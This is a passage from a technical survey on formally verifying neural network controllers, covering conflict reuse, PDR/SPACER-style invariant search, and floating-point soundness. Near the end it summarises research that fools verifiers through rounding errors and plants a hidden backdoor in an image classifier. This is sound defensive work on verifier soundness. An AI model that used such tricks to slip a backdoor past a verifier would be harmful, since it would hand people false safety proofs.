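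BICCOS, part of α,β-CROWN, tests shorter conflicts by running the verifier again (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*). It scores each choice by how much that choice improved the bound, drops those with both a multiplier of zero and a low score, and recomputes the bound. If the proof still succeeds, BICCOS adds the shorter conflict to all remaining cases as a cut. As with half-space lemmas, a multiplier of zero is not enough by itself to justify dropping a choice.

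BICCOS also examines cases with few fixed neurons first, since their conflicts are short from the start. Before the main search, it builds several small search trees that split on different neurons. Even an unshortened conflict can help in a different tree.

On one image classifier, Zhou and colleagues increased the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 52% using shortened conflicts alone. Adding the extra trees and, where useful, general-purpose cuts raised it to 54.5%. On another classifier, an average of 169 cuts reduced the number of cases from about 63,800 to 18,600. On a third, the average number of cases rose from about 1,570 to 26,600, but BICCOS also verified more images there, and the additional images may have been harder. Growing the extra trees took 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening conflicts took another 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems. These times are acceptable for a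 single difficult query but too long for every query in an IC3-style search.

The most recent of these methods computes relations between neurons in advance. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) fix each undecided neuron first as active and then as inactive, and run a quick bound computation each time. If one choice forces the status of another neuron, they record the implication. In the worked example, if the neuron is inactive at one step, the next state is at most 1/2, so the neuron is inactive at the following step too. They can then remove the second choice from any conflict that contains both. If these pairwise implications alone contradict the choices in a conflict, the conflict shrinks to at most two choices. They added the method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which then proved up to 34% more properties.

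### Carrying conflicts to another query

Verifiers normally discard their conflicts at the end of a query. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a verifier that reuses them when the network changes. The verifier first merges neurons to obtain a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output cannot exceed a given limit, neither can the original's. If the smaller network produces a false counterexample, the verifier splits one merged neuron back into two and tries again.

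Suppose the verifier has already proved that no violation is possible with the merged neuron active, and that a higher value of this neuron raises the output. Then the two restored neurons cannot both be active in a violation, provided that the other choices in the two searches closely match, including a specific status for every neuron in the later layers. Under the same conditions, a violation in fact requires both restored neurons to be inactive, because the merged neuron would be active if either of them were. It takes the larger of the two original weights on each incoming connection, so its input is at least as large as that of either restored neuron.

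Elboher and colleagues tested residual reasoning on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries. It reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of states in the search tree by 21.5%. Managing the stored conflicts took nearly 10% of the running time.

The controller stays the same throughout a SPACER-style search, which makes reuse simpler. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe a query by an input region X and a set Y of undesired outputs. They prove that a conflict remains valid for a new query on the same network if the new X lies inside the old X and the new Y lies inside the old Y. If the conflict were not valid for the new query, some input would produce a violation there with all the statuses in the conflict. The same input would also produce a violation in the old query, which the conflict rules out.

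Their tool stores conflicts separately for each query and loads only those that meet this condition. The table shows averages per task for three applications. The third column shows how often an inherited conflict eliminated a case or forced a neuron's status.

| Task | Conflicts recorded | Times used | Time without reuse (s) | Time with reuse (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding how far a digit image can change safely | 107 | 8.2 | 316 | 234 |
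| Checking a safety certificate for spacecraft docking | 7.9 | 1.7 | 84 | 44 |
| Finding which pixels determine a traffic sign's class | 92 | 2.3 | Fixed limit | Fixed limit |

Each stored conflict was rarely useful, perhaps because the tool does not shorten conflicts. A conflict can still save a lot of time the few times it is useful, if it eliminates large parts of the search tree. In the docking task, the verifier split the input region whenever a query timed out, and both halves inherited all the conflicts found so far.

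### Which conflicts survive in a SPACER-style search

In a SPACER-style query, X is the previous frame and Y is the obligation. Suppose the frame in the worked example is x ≤ 1.5 and the obligation is x ≥ 2. If the neuron is active, the next state is at most 1.25, so {active} is a conflict. It remains valid if the frame shrinks to x ≤ 1.2 or the obligation shrinks to x ≥ 3. It becomes invalid if the frame grows to x ≤ 2.5, because 2.5 moves to 2.75, or if the obligation grows to x ≥ 1, because 1.5 moves to 1.25.

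The next table applies the condition to the main operations of the search.

| Operation | Input region | Undesired next states | Old conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a lemma to the previous frame | Smaller | Same | Keep |
| Split an obligation into parts | Same | Smaller | Keep |
| Carry an obligation to a later frame | Larger | Same | Discard or recheck |
| Drop a literal from an obligation | Same | Larger | Discard or recheck |
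| Move from an obligation to its predecessors | Smaller | Different | Keep only if the new obligation lies inside the old one |

SPACER often changes queries in the wrong direction for reusing conflicts. For example, each literal that IC3 drops to widen a lemma enlarges the set of undesired next states. A verifier could reverse the order by trying the widest region first and adding literals back until the proof succeeds, so that each query inherits all the earlier conflicts. Elsaleh and colleagues face a similar problem in the digit task, where a binary search moves between larger and smaller changes to an image, so each query inherits conflicts only from earlier queries that allowed larger changes.

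Reversing the order does not help if the check assumes that the candidate lemma holds before the step. For the lemma x ≤ c, the check searches for a step that starts at or below c and ends above it. Lowering c shrinks the input region but enlarges the set of undesired next states, while raising c does the opposite. The condition therefore does not guarantee that conflicts remain valid in either direction.

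However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, an inactive neuron always leads to a next state of at most 1/2, so the conflict {inactive} is valid for every obligation x ≥ t with t above 1/2, whatever the frame. In the backward search that never ended, the obligation grew at every step, so the condition would have discarded this conflict every time even though it remained valid.

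To avoid this, a verifier could store the proved bound, x' ≤ 1/2, with the conflict and compare that bound with each new obligation. It could also store the frame lemmas that the proof used and keep the conflict for any frame that satisfies them. PICID's analysis already identifies the input bounds behind each contradiction, although its clauses contain only neuron statuses. The verifier would also have to store bounds from preprocessing, which PICID's proofs do not cover.

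A simpler option is to recheck an old conflict by fixing its statuses in the new query and computing the bounds once. BICCOS performs this kind of check when it shortens conflicts. Rechecking is worthwhile only if the conflict is likely to save more work than the check takes, so it suits short conflicts best.

It is unclear how much time this would save. Elsaleh and colleagues changed only the input region in their three tasks, never the set of undesired outputs, so their results don't measure reuse between different obligations. Conflicts also help only with queries that require splitting. In the docking task, the verifier solved 189 of the 680 queries without splitting the input region, so those queries produced no conflicts to reuse. One-step queries over small frames may often be just as easy.

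## Proving safety for unlimited time

FaBRIC and the tools in the yearly competition prove safety for a chosen number of steps. SPACER instead searches for an inductive invariant, which would prove a controller safe for unlimited time. Checking an invariant involves only one step of the closed loop, however long the machine will run. Finding one is harder, and existing methods for neural network controllers either leave it to the user or work only on restricted systems.

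### Checking an invariant that the user supplies

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) start from a candidate invariant and check whether any step of the system leaves it. General solvers such as Z3 can express the whole step but handle the network poorly. The network verifiers they tried could not express the plant, because they did not support operations such as adding a network's input to its output.

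They therefore split each step at the network's output with a condition they call a bridge, which specifies the commands the network may give in each state. A network verifier proves that the network satisfies the bridge everywhere in the candidate. Z3 then proves that no command the bridge allows can take the state out of the candidate. Neither tool has to analyse the network and the plant together.

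Their test system shows why the bridge has to mention states as well as commands. An object moves through a two-dimensional maze according to x' = x + 0.1a and y' = y + 0.1b, where a and b are the network's outputs. The candidate invariant is the rectangle with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. Somewhere in this rectangle the network moves the object to the right. A bridge about commands alone would have to allow that move everywhere, even at x = 0.95, where it leaves the rectangle. The algorithm therefore builds the bridge from cells:

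1. Take the whole candidate as the first cell.
2. Compute bounds on the network's outputs over the cell by linear relaxation.
3. Ask Z3 whether every command within these bounds keeps every state of the cell in the candidate. If so, the cell is finished.
4. If every such command takes every state of the cell out of the candidate, report that the candidate is not inductive.
5. Otherwise, halve the cell along each state variable and repeat from step 2 for the parts.

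For the candidate [0, 1.5] in the worked example, one cell is enough. The network's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the next state is at most 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

The table gives times for the maze, with a limit of one hour.

| Neurons | Z3 on the whole step (s) | Divided check (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 | 0.73 |
| 2 × 48 | 410 | 0.52 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 |
| 2 × 64 | Over 3,600 | 0.76 |
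| 2 × 1,024 | Over 3,600 | 1.94 |

In a second version of the maze, noise reduces each move by up to half. The divided check proved all nine networks safe in this version in at most 5.2 seconds. In the first version, it showed that the candidate invariant was not inductive for one of the nine, a network with 2 × 128 neurons. That controller might still be safe, but a proof would need a different invariant.

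The maze has only two state variables, so each split creates four cells. The quadrotor has twelve, so a split would create 4,096. The difficulty of such a check is also hard to predict from network size, since Clip-and-Verify took 22 hours on a similar problem for a two-dimensional quadrotor. The algorithm can also run forever. If a state in the candidate moves exactly to the candidate's boundary, the bounds on any cell around that state may extend slightly past the boundary, however small the cell is.

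Zhou and Tripakis chose the candidate by hand and left generating it automatically to future work. IC3 could supply candidates, and when a check failed, it would also turn the state that leaves the candidate into a new obligation.

### Building an invariant from predicates

Predicate abstraction constructs the invariant itself. A predicate is a condition on the state, such as x ≥ 3, and states that satisfy the same predicates form one group. A solver determines which groups the system can move between in a single step. If no path through the groups leads from the initial states to the bad ones, the system is safe, and all the groups on paths from the initial states together form an inductive invariant.

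With the single predicate x ≥ 3, the worked example has two groups. The group below 3 contains both the initial states and 2.8, which steps to 3.2, so the groups allow a path from the initial states to the bad states. This path is spurious because no real run follows it. Adding the predicate x ≤ 1.5 separates the initial states from 2.8. Every step from the group x ≤ 1.5 stays in that group, which proves safety.

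Counterexample-guided refinement automates the choice of predicates. It starts with no predicates, finds a path to a bad group and checks whether a real run can follow that path. If no run can, it adds predicates to remove the path and tries again. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, by Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, applies this method to ReLU networks that choose one of several actions. Each state consists of whole numbers within fixed limits.

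The network adds a new reason for a path to be spurious. Suppose a robot stands at a whole-number position, positions 4 to 6 form one group, and positions 7 to 9 are bad. Moving right takes the robot three places, so it reaches a bad position from anywhere in the group. The network moves the robot right at 6 but left at 4 and 5. Because of position 6, the abstraction contains a step from the group to the bad positions. If real runs reach only position 4 in the group, they never take that step. Ordinary predicate abstraction cannot exploit this, because only the network's output prevents the failure.

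An earlier method from the same research group adds a predicate that separates the reached state, 4, from the state that justified the abstract step, 6. With one predicate per state variable and the cut placed at 6, the new predicate is x ≥ 6. If the network also moved right at 5, positions 4 and 5 would stay in the same abstract state and another round would be needed. A cut halfway between the two states, x ≥ 5, would succeed immediately.

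Vinzent and colleagues tried several positions for the cut and tried using fewer variables. To choose the variables, they adapted VeriX. A solver checks which variables can move from their values in the second state towards those in the reached state without changing the network's decision. Those variables need no predicate. This resembles how IC3 drops literals from a lemma, but it applies to the network's decision.

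Their benchmarks are planning problems in which moves can fail. In the block-stacking problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks lie on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. Each network has two hidden layers. The table shows the earlier method's average times in seconds over ten runs. Each run had a 12-hour limit, and runs that exceeded it count as 24 hours.

| Problem | 2 × 16 neurons | 2 × 32 neurons | 2 × 64 neurons |
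|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 5.1 | 19 | 160 |
| 6 blocks | 92 | 150 | 13,000 |
| 8 blocks | 13,000 | 80,000 | None finished |
| 8-puzzle | 42 | 32,000 | 65,000 |
| 4 blocks, network considers move costs | 15 | 1,400 | 69,000 |
| 6 blocks, network considers move costs | 950 | 32,000 | None finished |

The smallest 8-puzzle network was unsafe, and the other 15 solved cases were safe. The final abstractions were small, averaging about 20 to 130 predicates. Choosing variables with VeriX reduced the number of predicates that came from the network's decisions. For one network with six blocks, this number fell from 18 to 10, but the number of other predicates rose and the total stayed at 38. No variant was consistently fastest. Even with random choices of variables and cuts, the runtime was within the same order of magnitude as that of the best variant in more than half of the cases. The choice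 of what to generalise therefore had little measurable effect on these problems, although Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show an effect.

When states are whole numbers, refinement by separating pairs of states always removes a spurious path eventually, because there are finitely many states. This is not guaranteed when states are real-valued. Refinement for ordinary spurious paths also works backward from the bad states, so in the worked example it could keep adding the thresholds 2 + (2/3)^k forever.

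### PDR for continuous motion

In *Generalized Property-Directed Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Suenaga and Ishizawa (2019) keep the structure of PDR but apply it to hybrid systems without neural networks. A hybrid system has several modes. Within a mode, the state follows a differential equation, and at certain points the system jumps to another mode. Their algorithm, HGPDR, adapts GPDR, the predecessor of SPACER.

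One step in HGPDR is continuous motion followed by a jump. A run can also reach a bad state between jumps, so HGPDR adds an extra frame after the last ordinary one. This extra frame contains every state that continuous motion alone can reach from the last ordinary frame, and HGPDR starts its search for bad states in it.

To find a predecessor of a state, the tool simulates the differential equation backward in time. If the path meets the previous frame, the tool has found a predecessor. If the path first leaves the region in which the mode may operate, the tool concludes that there is none. If neither happens within the simulated time, it stops without an answer.

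Each simulation follows a single state, so the obligations are single states too. Suenaga and Ishizawa considered carrying whole conditions backward but judged that this would take too much computation. They also restrict the assignments at jumps so that a simulation can run backward through the jumps. The tool therefore has no equivalent of model-based projection. It also does not generalise lemmas. When it finds that an obligation is unreachable, it shows the previous frame, the motion and the excluded state, and prompts the user for a lemma.

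The tool manages the frames, finds predecessors, tries to push lemmas forward and detects when the proof is complete. Its published test uses one two-mode automaton in which the state circles the origin and x must not exceed 1.

| Initial states | Result | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The origin | Invariant | 5 |
| x ≤ 1/2 | Counterexample | 5 |
| x and y both between 0 and 1/2 | Invariant | 8 |

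In one question, the state to exclude had y = −1.889. The current mode permits only y ≥ 0, so the user supplied that bound as the lemma. In another, the reachable set had a curved boundary, and the user gave a box around it instead. Neither answer required much insight, and a numerical verifier could produce similar ones by bounding each coordinate. Suenaga and Ishizawa suggest combining tools for continuous motion with interpolation. Their experiment is only a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many questions a larger system would raise.

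### Whether a complete transfer exists

No published system appears to run IC3, PDR or SPACER from start to finish on a neural network controller, with a numerical verifier answering the queries about the network, though there may be a little-known paper from 2025 or 2026 that does.

The closest attempt with symbolic tools used nuXmv, a general model checker whose algorithms include IC3. Vinzent and colleagues report that earlier experiments encoded neural policies for nuXmv, but only policy predicate abstraction proved any of them safe. So giving the network to a general model checker as one more formula is not a promising way to complete the transfer.

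Policy predicate abstraction finds invariants for networks, but its predicates apply to the whole analysis. A SPACER lemma, by contrast, belongs to particular frames and can help the search even if it fails at later steps. Twenty predicates can also distinguish up to about a million groups, though many of these may be empty or unreachable. Zhou and Tripakis provide a fast check but no search, while HGPDR searches without a generalisation method of its own. Even if the two were combined, it would still be unclear whether the search ends.

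### Why the search may never end

No algorithm can decide safety for all systems with real-valued states, so no version of SPACER can finish on every problem. A more practical difficulty is that a safe system may have no invariant that the algorithm can represent.

For example, suppose each step rotates the plane by one radian about the origin. Rotation preserves distance from the origin, so a run that starts at distance 1 never reaches distance 2, and the disc of radius 1 is an inductive invariant that proves it. But no finite union of polygons can contain that run and be inductive. Rotation also preserves area, so each step would have to map the union exactly onto itself and its corners onto corners. Since there are finitely many corners, each would eventually return to its starting point, which is impossible because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn. A search that uses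 only linear inequalities therefore cannot complete this proof.

If damping also reduces the distance from the origin by 1% at each step, a regular polygon with 23 sides is an invariant. Each step maps the polygon into a disc with 0.99 times its outer radius. This disc fits inside the polygon, because the largest disc that does has 0.9907 times the outer radius. A square is not an invariant, because the rotation moves its corners outside it. This construction needs more half-spaces as the damping gets weaker.

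A suitable invariant exists in the worked example, and the search is endless only because the lemmas are poorly chosen. In *Property Directed Abstract Interpretation*, Rinetzky and Shoham describe how PDR can escape such a search. A plain backward analysis collects the states that lead to bad ones until it finds no more. PDR collects them separately for each number of steps and may add other states, provided that no run reaches them in the available steps. Adding these states is called lemma generalisation. PDR can stop as soon as two neighbouring sets are equal. Rinetzky and Shoham prove that this scheme can represent every inductive invariant that establishes safety, but a run of PDR may never choose the right states to add.

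### Keeping the frames convex

One way to restrict these choices is to require each frame to be a single convex polyhedron, which is like a polytope but may be unbounded. Static analysis of software has long used such sets. A traditional analysis starts with the initial states and computes their image. It then takes the convex hull of the old set and the image, and repeats both steps until the set stops growing.

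Suppose runs in the worked example begin in [1.5, 1.9]. The upper end of the hull stays at 1.9, but the lower end moves to 1.25, 0.875, 0.4375 and so on. It approaches 0 without reaching it, so the analysis does not finish. The usual remedy is widening, which discards a bound that keeps moving. Here it leaves x ≤ 1.9, which is inductive and excludes every bad state.

*Property Directed Polyhedral Abstraction* (Bjørner and Gurfinkel, 2015) combines this kind of analysis with PDR. A traditional analysis spends much of its time computing convex hulls and eliminating variables exactly. Their algorithm replaces both with interpolation and model-based projection, which it performs only when an obligation requires them. In the example, the bad states lie above the initial ones, so a lemma such as x ≤ 1.9 is enough to prove safety, and the algorithm never needs a lower bound. It can also switch between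 convex and non-convex invariants, depending on the property.

This fits well with numerical verification, because a half-space from an upper bound on d·x' already contains the convex hull of the image. The verifier doesn't have to construct the hull or list the network's linear regions. The numerical solver would have to provide three things:

- directions for the half-spaces
- a sound upper bound in each direction, over the frame and the initial states
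- a region of predecessors around any state that still leads to an obligation.

Existing verifiers provide the second directly, and the other two have partial solutions.

For the ground robot whose paths pass on both sides of an obstacle, however, the algorithm has to use a non-convex lemma or divide the state space. Convexity also doesn't ensure termination. The search on the worked example was endless even though all its frames were intervals, which are convex.

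### Learning from a series of lemmas

V K and colleagues address endless searches with three rules for examining the lemmas found so far. An extended version of their paper adds experiments with rational numbers, which are closer to control problems than the whole numbers used in the original tests.

Their first rule, Subsume, replaces several similar lemmas with a stronger one. Suppose three lemmas exclude the regions

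x = 2 and y ≤ 3, x = 4 and y ≤ 5, x = 8 and y ≤ 9.

The convex hull of these regions is 2 ≤ x ≤ 8 and y ≤ x + 1. The rule gives a candidate lemma that excludes the whole hull, and a solver checks that no run of the relevant length enters it. Each point in the hull is expressed as a weighted average of the points that define the old regions. These conditions are linear, so a linear programming solver could handle them. Only the check of the new lemma involves the system, and for a controller it would be a full verification query.

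Concretize shrinks an obligation to a simpler region, as in the program that adds b to a. It applies when the coefficients in a series of lemmas keep changing, which suggests that no single linear lemma will describe the pattern. The rule takes a state that the lemmas do not yet exclude. It then replaces each condition that combines variables by a separate bound on each variable. At the state x = 0, y = 0, for example, it replaces x + y ≤ 0 with x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0. The new region is smaller but still contains the state. A numerical solver could do this with simple arithmetic or use one of the methods that already produce boxes of predecessors.

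The Conjecture rule handles lemmas that are true only because little time has passed. In one program, a state is bad if a ≥ 100 and b ≠ c, and a can grow by 1 per step. SPACER first proves that a is at most 1, then that it is at most 2, and so on for 100 rounds. When this pattern repeats, the rule drops a ≥ 100 from the obligation, so SPACER checks whether b ≠ c is possible at all. The larger obligation, like an outer set of predecessors, may include harmless states, so reaching one of them doesn't count as a counterexample.

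The next table compares the best configuration of SPACER with the best configuration of GSPACER, which adds these rules. The problems come from solver competitions held between 2018 and 2021, and each tool had ten minutes per problem.

| Numbers | Problems | Safe, SPACER | Safe, GSPACER | Unsafe, SPACER | Unsafe, GSPACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 2,739 | 1,278 | 1,417 | 826 | 800 |
| Rational | 875 | 363 | 380 | 128 | 128 |

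Most of the improvement on whole numbers came from Subsume, which solved 1,377 safe problems without the other two rules. Looking for better invariants wastes time on unsafe problems. The gain on rational numbers was small, but the tools often solved different problems. Choosing the best configuration for each problem would bring the number of safe problems solved to 424. V K and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the choice of test problems. None of the problems comes from a neural network controller, so neither result predicts how well the rules would work on such controllers.

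The rules also depend on exact comparisons. GSPACER groups lemmas that have the same form and differ only in their numbers, and Subsume also requires the coefficients of the variables to match. Two half-spaces from a floating-point solver would rarely have exactly equal coefficients, so Subsume would seldom apply. A numerical version could allow a small tolerance or restrict its half-spaces to a fixed list of directions, so that lemmas in the same direction would differ only in their offsets.

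None of the three rules would make the search terminate on the worked example. Each new lemma, such as x < 2.444, excludes everything that the earlier ones exclude, so their convex hull adds nothing. The coefficient of x never changes, so Concretize does not apply. Conjecture cannot help because dropping the only condition from the obligation x ≥ 3 would leave the whole state space, including the initial states.

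A numerical method could instead extrapolate the offsets. The first three are 3, 2.667 and 2.444. The second decrease is two thirds of the first, and if this ratio continues, the offsets approach 2. The lemma x ≤ 2 is inductive and would complete the proof. If rounding produced x ≤ 2.001, the check would fail, because 2.001 moves to 2.0015, which exceeds the bound. The method should also test values slightly beyond the estimated limit, such as 1.99.

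### Deciding when two frames are equal

Gurfinkel's condition for stopping PDR is that F_{i+1} lies inside F_i. Since F_i always lies inside F_{i+1}, the two frames are then equal. This condition is easy to test if every lemma is a half-space. For each lemma d·x ≤ c in F_i, a linear program finds the maximum of d·x over F_{i+1}, and the lemma holds there if that maximum is at most c.

Checking whether two frames are equal is harder when lemmas exclude bounded polytopes, because each polytope leaves a hole in the frame. It is then simpler to consider the excluded states, which Rinetzky and Shoham call anti-frames. If a lemma in F_i excludes the polytope q, the lemma also holds throughout F_{i+1} when q lies in the union of the polytopes that F_{i+1} excludes. The frames are equal when this is true of every polytope that F_i excludes.

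A union of polytopes can contain a polytope that no single member contains. For example, [1.8, 2.6] and [2.5, 3] together cover the interval [1.9, 3], but neither contains it. In one dimension, sorting the endpoints is enough to check this. In higher dimensions, a solver has to show that no state in the polytope q lies outside every member. A state lies outside a polytope if it violates at least one of the polytope's inequalities, so the solver has to consider every way of choosing one inequality from each member to violate, with a linear program for each choice. With k members of m faces each, there are m^k choices. For ten boxes in the quadrotor's 12-dimensional state space, that is 24^10, or about 6 × 10^13. Solvers can eliminate many choices together, as they can with neuron statuses, but no known method is fast in every case.

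A fast general test would also solve 3-SAT. Let q be the cube in which each variable ranges from 0 to 1, and treat values above 1/2 as true. For each clause, add the box of points at which all three entries are false. For "a or b or not c", this box is a ≤ 1/2, b ≤ 1/2 and c ≥ 1/2. A point outside all the boxes gives an assignment that satisfies every clause, and a satisfying assignment gives a corner of the cube outside all the boxes. The boxes therefore cover the cube exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause.

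Forward reachability faces the same problem when used to prove safety for unlimited time. It can stop once a newly computed set lies in the union of the earlier ones. Zhou and Tripakis mention a 2021 method by Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker that uses polyhedral reachable sets to prove safety for unlimited time when the controller has finitely many actions.

SPACER can usually avoid the geometric test, because the frames must be equal once every lemma of F_i has moved forward to F_{i+1}. With an exact solver, avoiding the test never misses a pair of equal frames. If the frames are equal as sets, every step from F_i ends in F_{i+1}, and therefore in F_i, so each lemma passes the check for moving forward.

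With a numerical verifier, a lemma can fail that check just because the bounds are loose. Suppose F_2 in the worked example excludes [1.8, 2.6] and [2.5, 3], while F_1 has these lemmas and another that excludes [1.9, 3]. Both frames then contain exactly the states below 1.8. To push the extra lemma, the verifier must show that every next state is below 1.9. The stored bound 7x/6 allows values up to 2.1, so the check fails, although the true next states are below 1.7. The containment test succeeds because it compares only the excluded intervals and doesn't involve the network.

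A numerical SPACER could therefore push lemmas first and use the containment test for any that cannot be pushed. Either test may fail on frames that are equal, which would prolong the search unnecessarily. Wrongly accepting two different frames as equal would be much worse, because it could produce a false proof of safety. To guard against this, a separate program could check whether the final frame is an invariant, using a method like that of Zhou and Tripakis, without relying on any bounds from the search.

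## Rounding errors and false proofs

SPACER's solver computes with exact fractions, which can become long. In the backward search that never ended, the threshold 2 + (2/3)^k has the denominator 3^k, which reaches 17 digits at k = 34. Network verifiers use floating-point numbers instead. These keep about 16 significant digits in the 64-bit format and 7 in the 32-bit format, so the processor rounds the result of almost every operation. Linear programming solvers also accept solutions that violate a constraint slightly, often by up to 10⁻⁶, because rounding would otherwise make them reject correct ones.

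### A false proof of safety

Suppose runs in the worked example begin in [0, 2 + 10⁻⁶]. A run's distance from 2 grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so the run from 2 + 10⁻⁶ is at 2.97 after 34 steps and reaches a bad state at the 35th.

A SPACER-style search could try the lemma x ≤ 2 + 10⁻⁶. The highest next state is 2 + 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which violates the lemma by only 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ therefore accepts the lemma, first for F_1 and then for F_2. The two frames are now equal, so the search reports that the system is safe for unlimited time. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would catch this error but would allow the same error for runs that begin in [0, 2 + 10⁻⁹], which first fail at step 52.

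Rounding can cause a false proof even with no tolerance. With the weakest lemmas, each new threshold is 2(t + 1)/3, where t is the previous one. In 64-bit arithmetic, this sequence stops changing at 2 + 2⁻⁵¹ after roughly 90 steps, because no 64-bit number lies between that value and 2. Two neighbouring frames then appear equal, which ends a search that would never end in exact arithmetic. The final frame, x < 2 + 2⁻⁵¹, is not an invariant, because real-valued states just below the limit move above it.

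Such errors have a limited effect over a fixed horizon. If each one-step check in this system is wrong by at most 10⁻⁶, the errors can grow to about 0.00011 over ten steps. A ten-step proof is still correct if its sets stay farther than that from the bad states. An inductive proof covers any number of steps, so no fixed distance is enough when the system magnifies errors.

A wrong lemma can also support other wrong lemmas. Suppose the system has a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 whenever x is above 2.5. Once the frames contain x ≤ 2 + 10⁻⁶, later queries exclude all states above that limit. Even an exact solver would then confirm that the counter never increases, although it does in the run above.

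### Errors in obligations and errors in lemmas

Obligations only direct the search, so rounding errors in them cause extra work. If rounding raises the threshold 8/3 to 2.6667, the search may need another obligation for the few predecessors the region misses. If rounding lowers it to 2.6666, the region can cause a false alarm, as outer sets of predecessors can, but a replay in exact arithmetic shows that the alarm is false.

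A lemma depends on the verifier's finding that no step leads into some region. If that finding is wrong, the lemma can remove reachable states from a frame, and there is no run to replay that would reveal the error. When the verifier looks for steps that break a lemma, it should therefore count near misses as violations, which it did not do with the tolerance in the example.

Errors in intermediate lemmas do no lasting harm if a separate, exact check confirms that the final frame is an invariant.

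### Networks that pass verification and fail in use

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, which describes a network exactly as a mixed-integer program. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then took the allowed image closest to being misclassified and added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. They tried 64 images with five ways of executing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had wrongly ruled out.

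CROWN, a verifier based on linear relaxation, did not make this mistake on the darkened images of digits, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about them. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they could make CROWN produce a false proof too.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network that computes ω + 1 − ω for a very large ω. The correct result is 1, but if ω is 2⁵⁴, 64-bit floating point cannot represent ω + 1, and the result is 0 unless the 1 is added last. The network adds the 1 last, but the solver inside MIPVerify may use another order. The researchers tested 8,500 parameter combinations with three solvers, and MIPVerify missed the unsafe inputs every time. They also used this construction to give an image classifier a hidden backdoor, activated by changing one corner pixel.

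Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not fully solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified program that computes in exact fractions. The program certifies an image by bounding how fast the network's output can change with its input. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic.

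The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those certified. On a network for colour photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. On the unaltered networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual size of image change, only for specially constructed inputs and changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

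These experiments used image classifiers, and the most serious failures required a maliciously designed network. An ordinary controller probably makes much smaller rounding errors in a single step. But as the worked example shows, the system can magnify a tiny error, so even small errors may still make an inductive proof unsound.

The hardware also matters. Murray describes earlier work on backdoors that activate only with a particular order of addition or numerical precision. In February 2026, the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) presented a verifier that can bound the errors behind such backdoors. A publication is still in preparation. Rounding can also change basic properties of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does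 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Their proofs therefore strictly apply only to an idealised network without rounding errors, and they depend on the verifier's own rounding errors not changing the result.

### Rounding outward

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. To cover the deployed network too, it must widen the bounds by the largest rounding error the network could make.

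Murray developed a certifier that accounts for both kinds of error and compared it with GPUPoly, which propagates linear bounds and adds a rounding term to each product. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each tool certified. For the 32-bit results, Murray tightened the error bound using measurements of the network made before deployment. The two tools allowed differently shaped sets of image changes, so the effect of rounding is clearest when comparing results from the same tool.

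| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| Characters (EMNIST-ByClass) | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| Characters (EMNIST-Balanced) | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly's rounding terms grow with the width and depth of the network, and on four of the five networks almost nothing could still be proved. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates. The controllers in the yearly competition are small, so running them that way may be practical where the hardware supports it. Jia and Rinard add that such a guarantee holds only for the implementation the verifier assumed, so a faster convolution method or a less precise chip can invalidate it.

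### Safety margins and delta-decisions

Another remedy is to require every step to satisfy the lemma by a margin m, so that the lemma x ≤ c passes only if the next state is at most c − m. For c from 1 to 2, the highest next state that matters is 3c/2 − 1, so c can be at most 2 − 2m. A margin of 10⁻⁵ excludes the false lemma but still allows every c from 1 to 1.99998. The margin also rejects some correct proofs. If runs began in [0, 2], the system would be safe in exact arithmetic, but no lemma of this form would have a positive margin.

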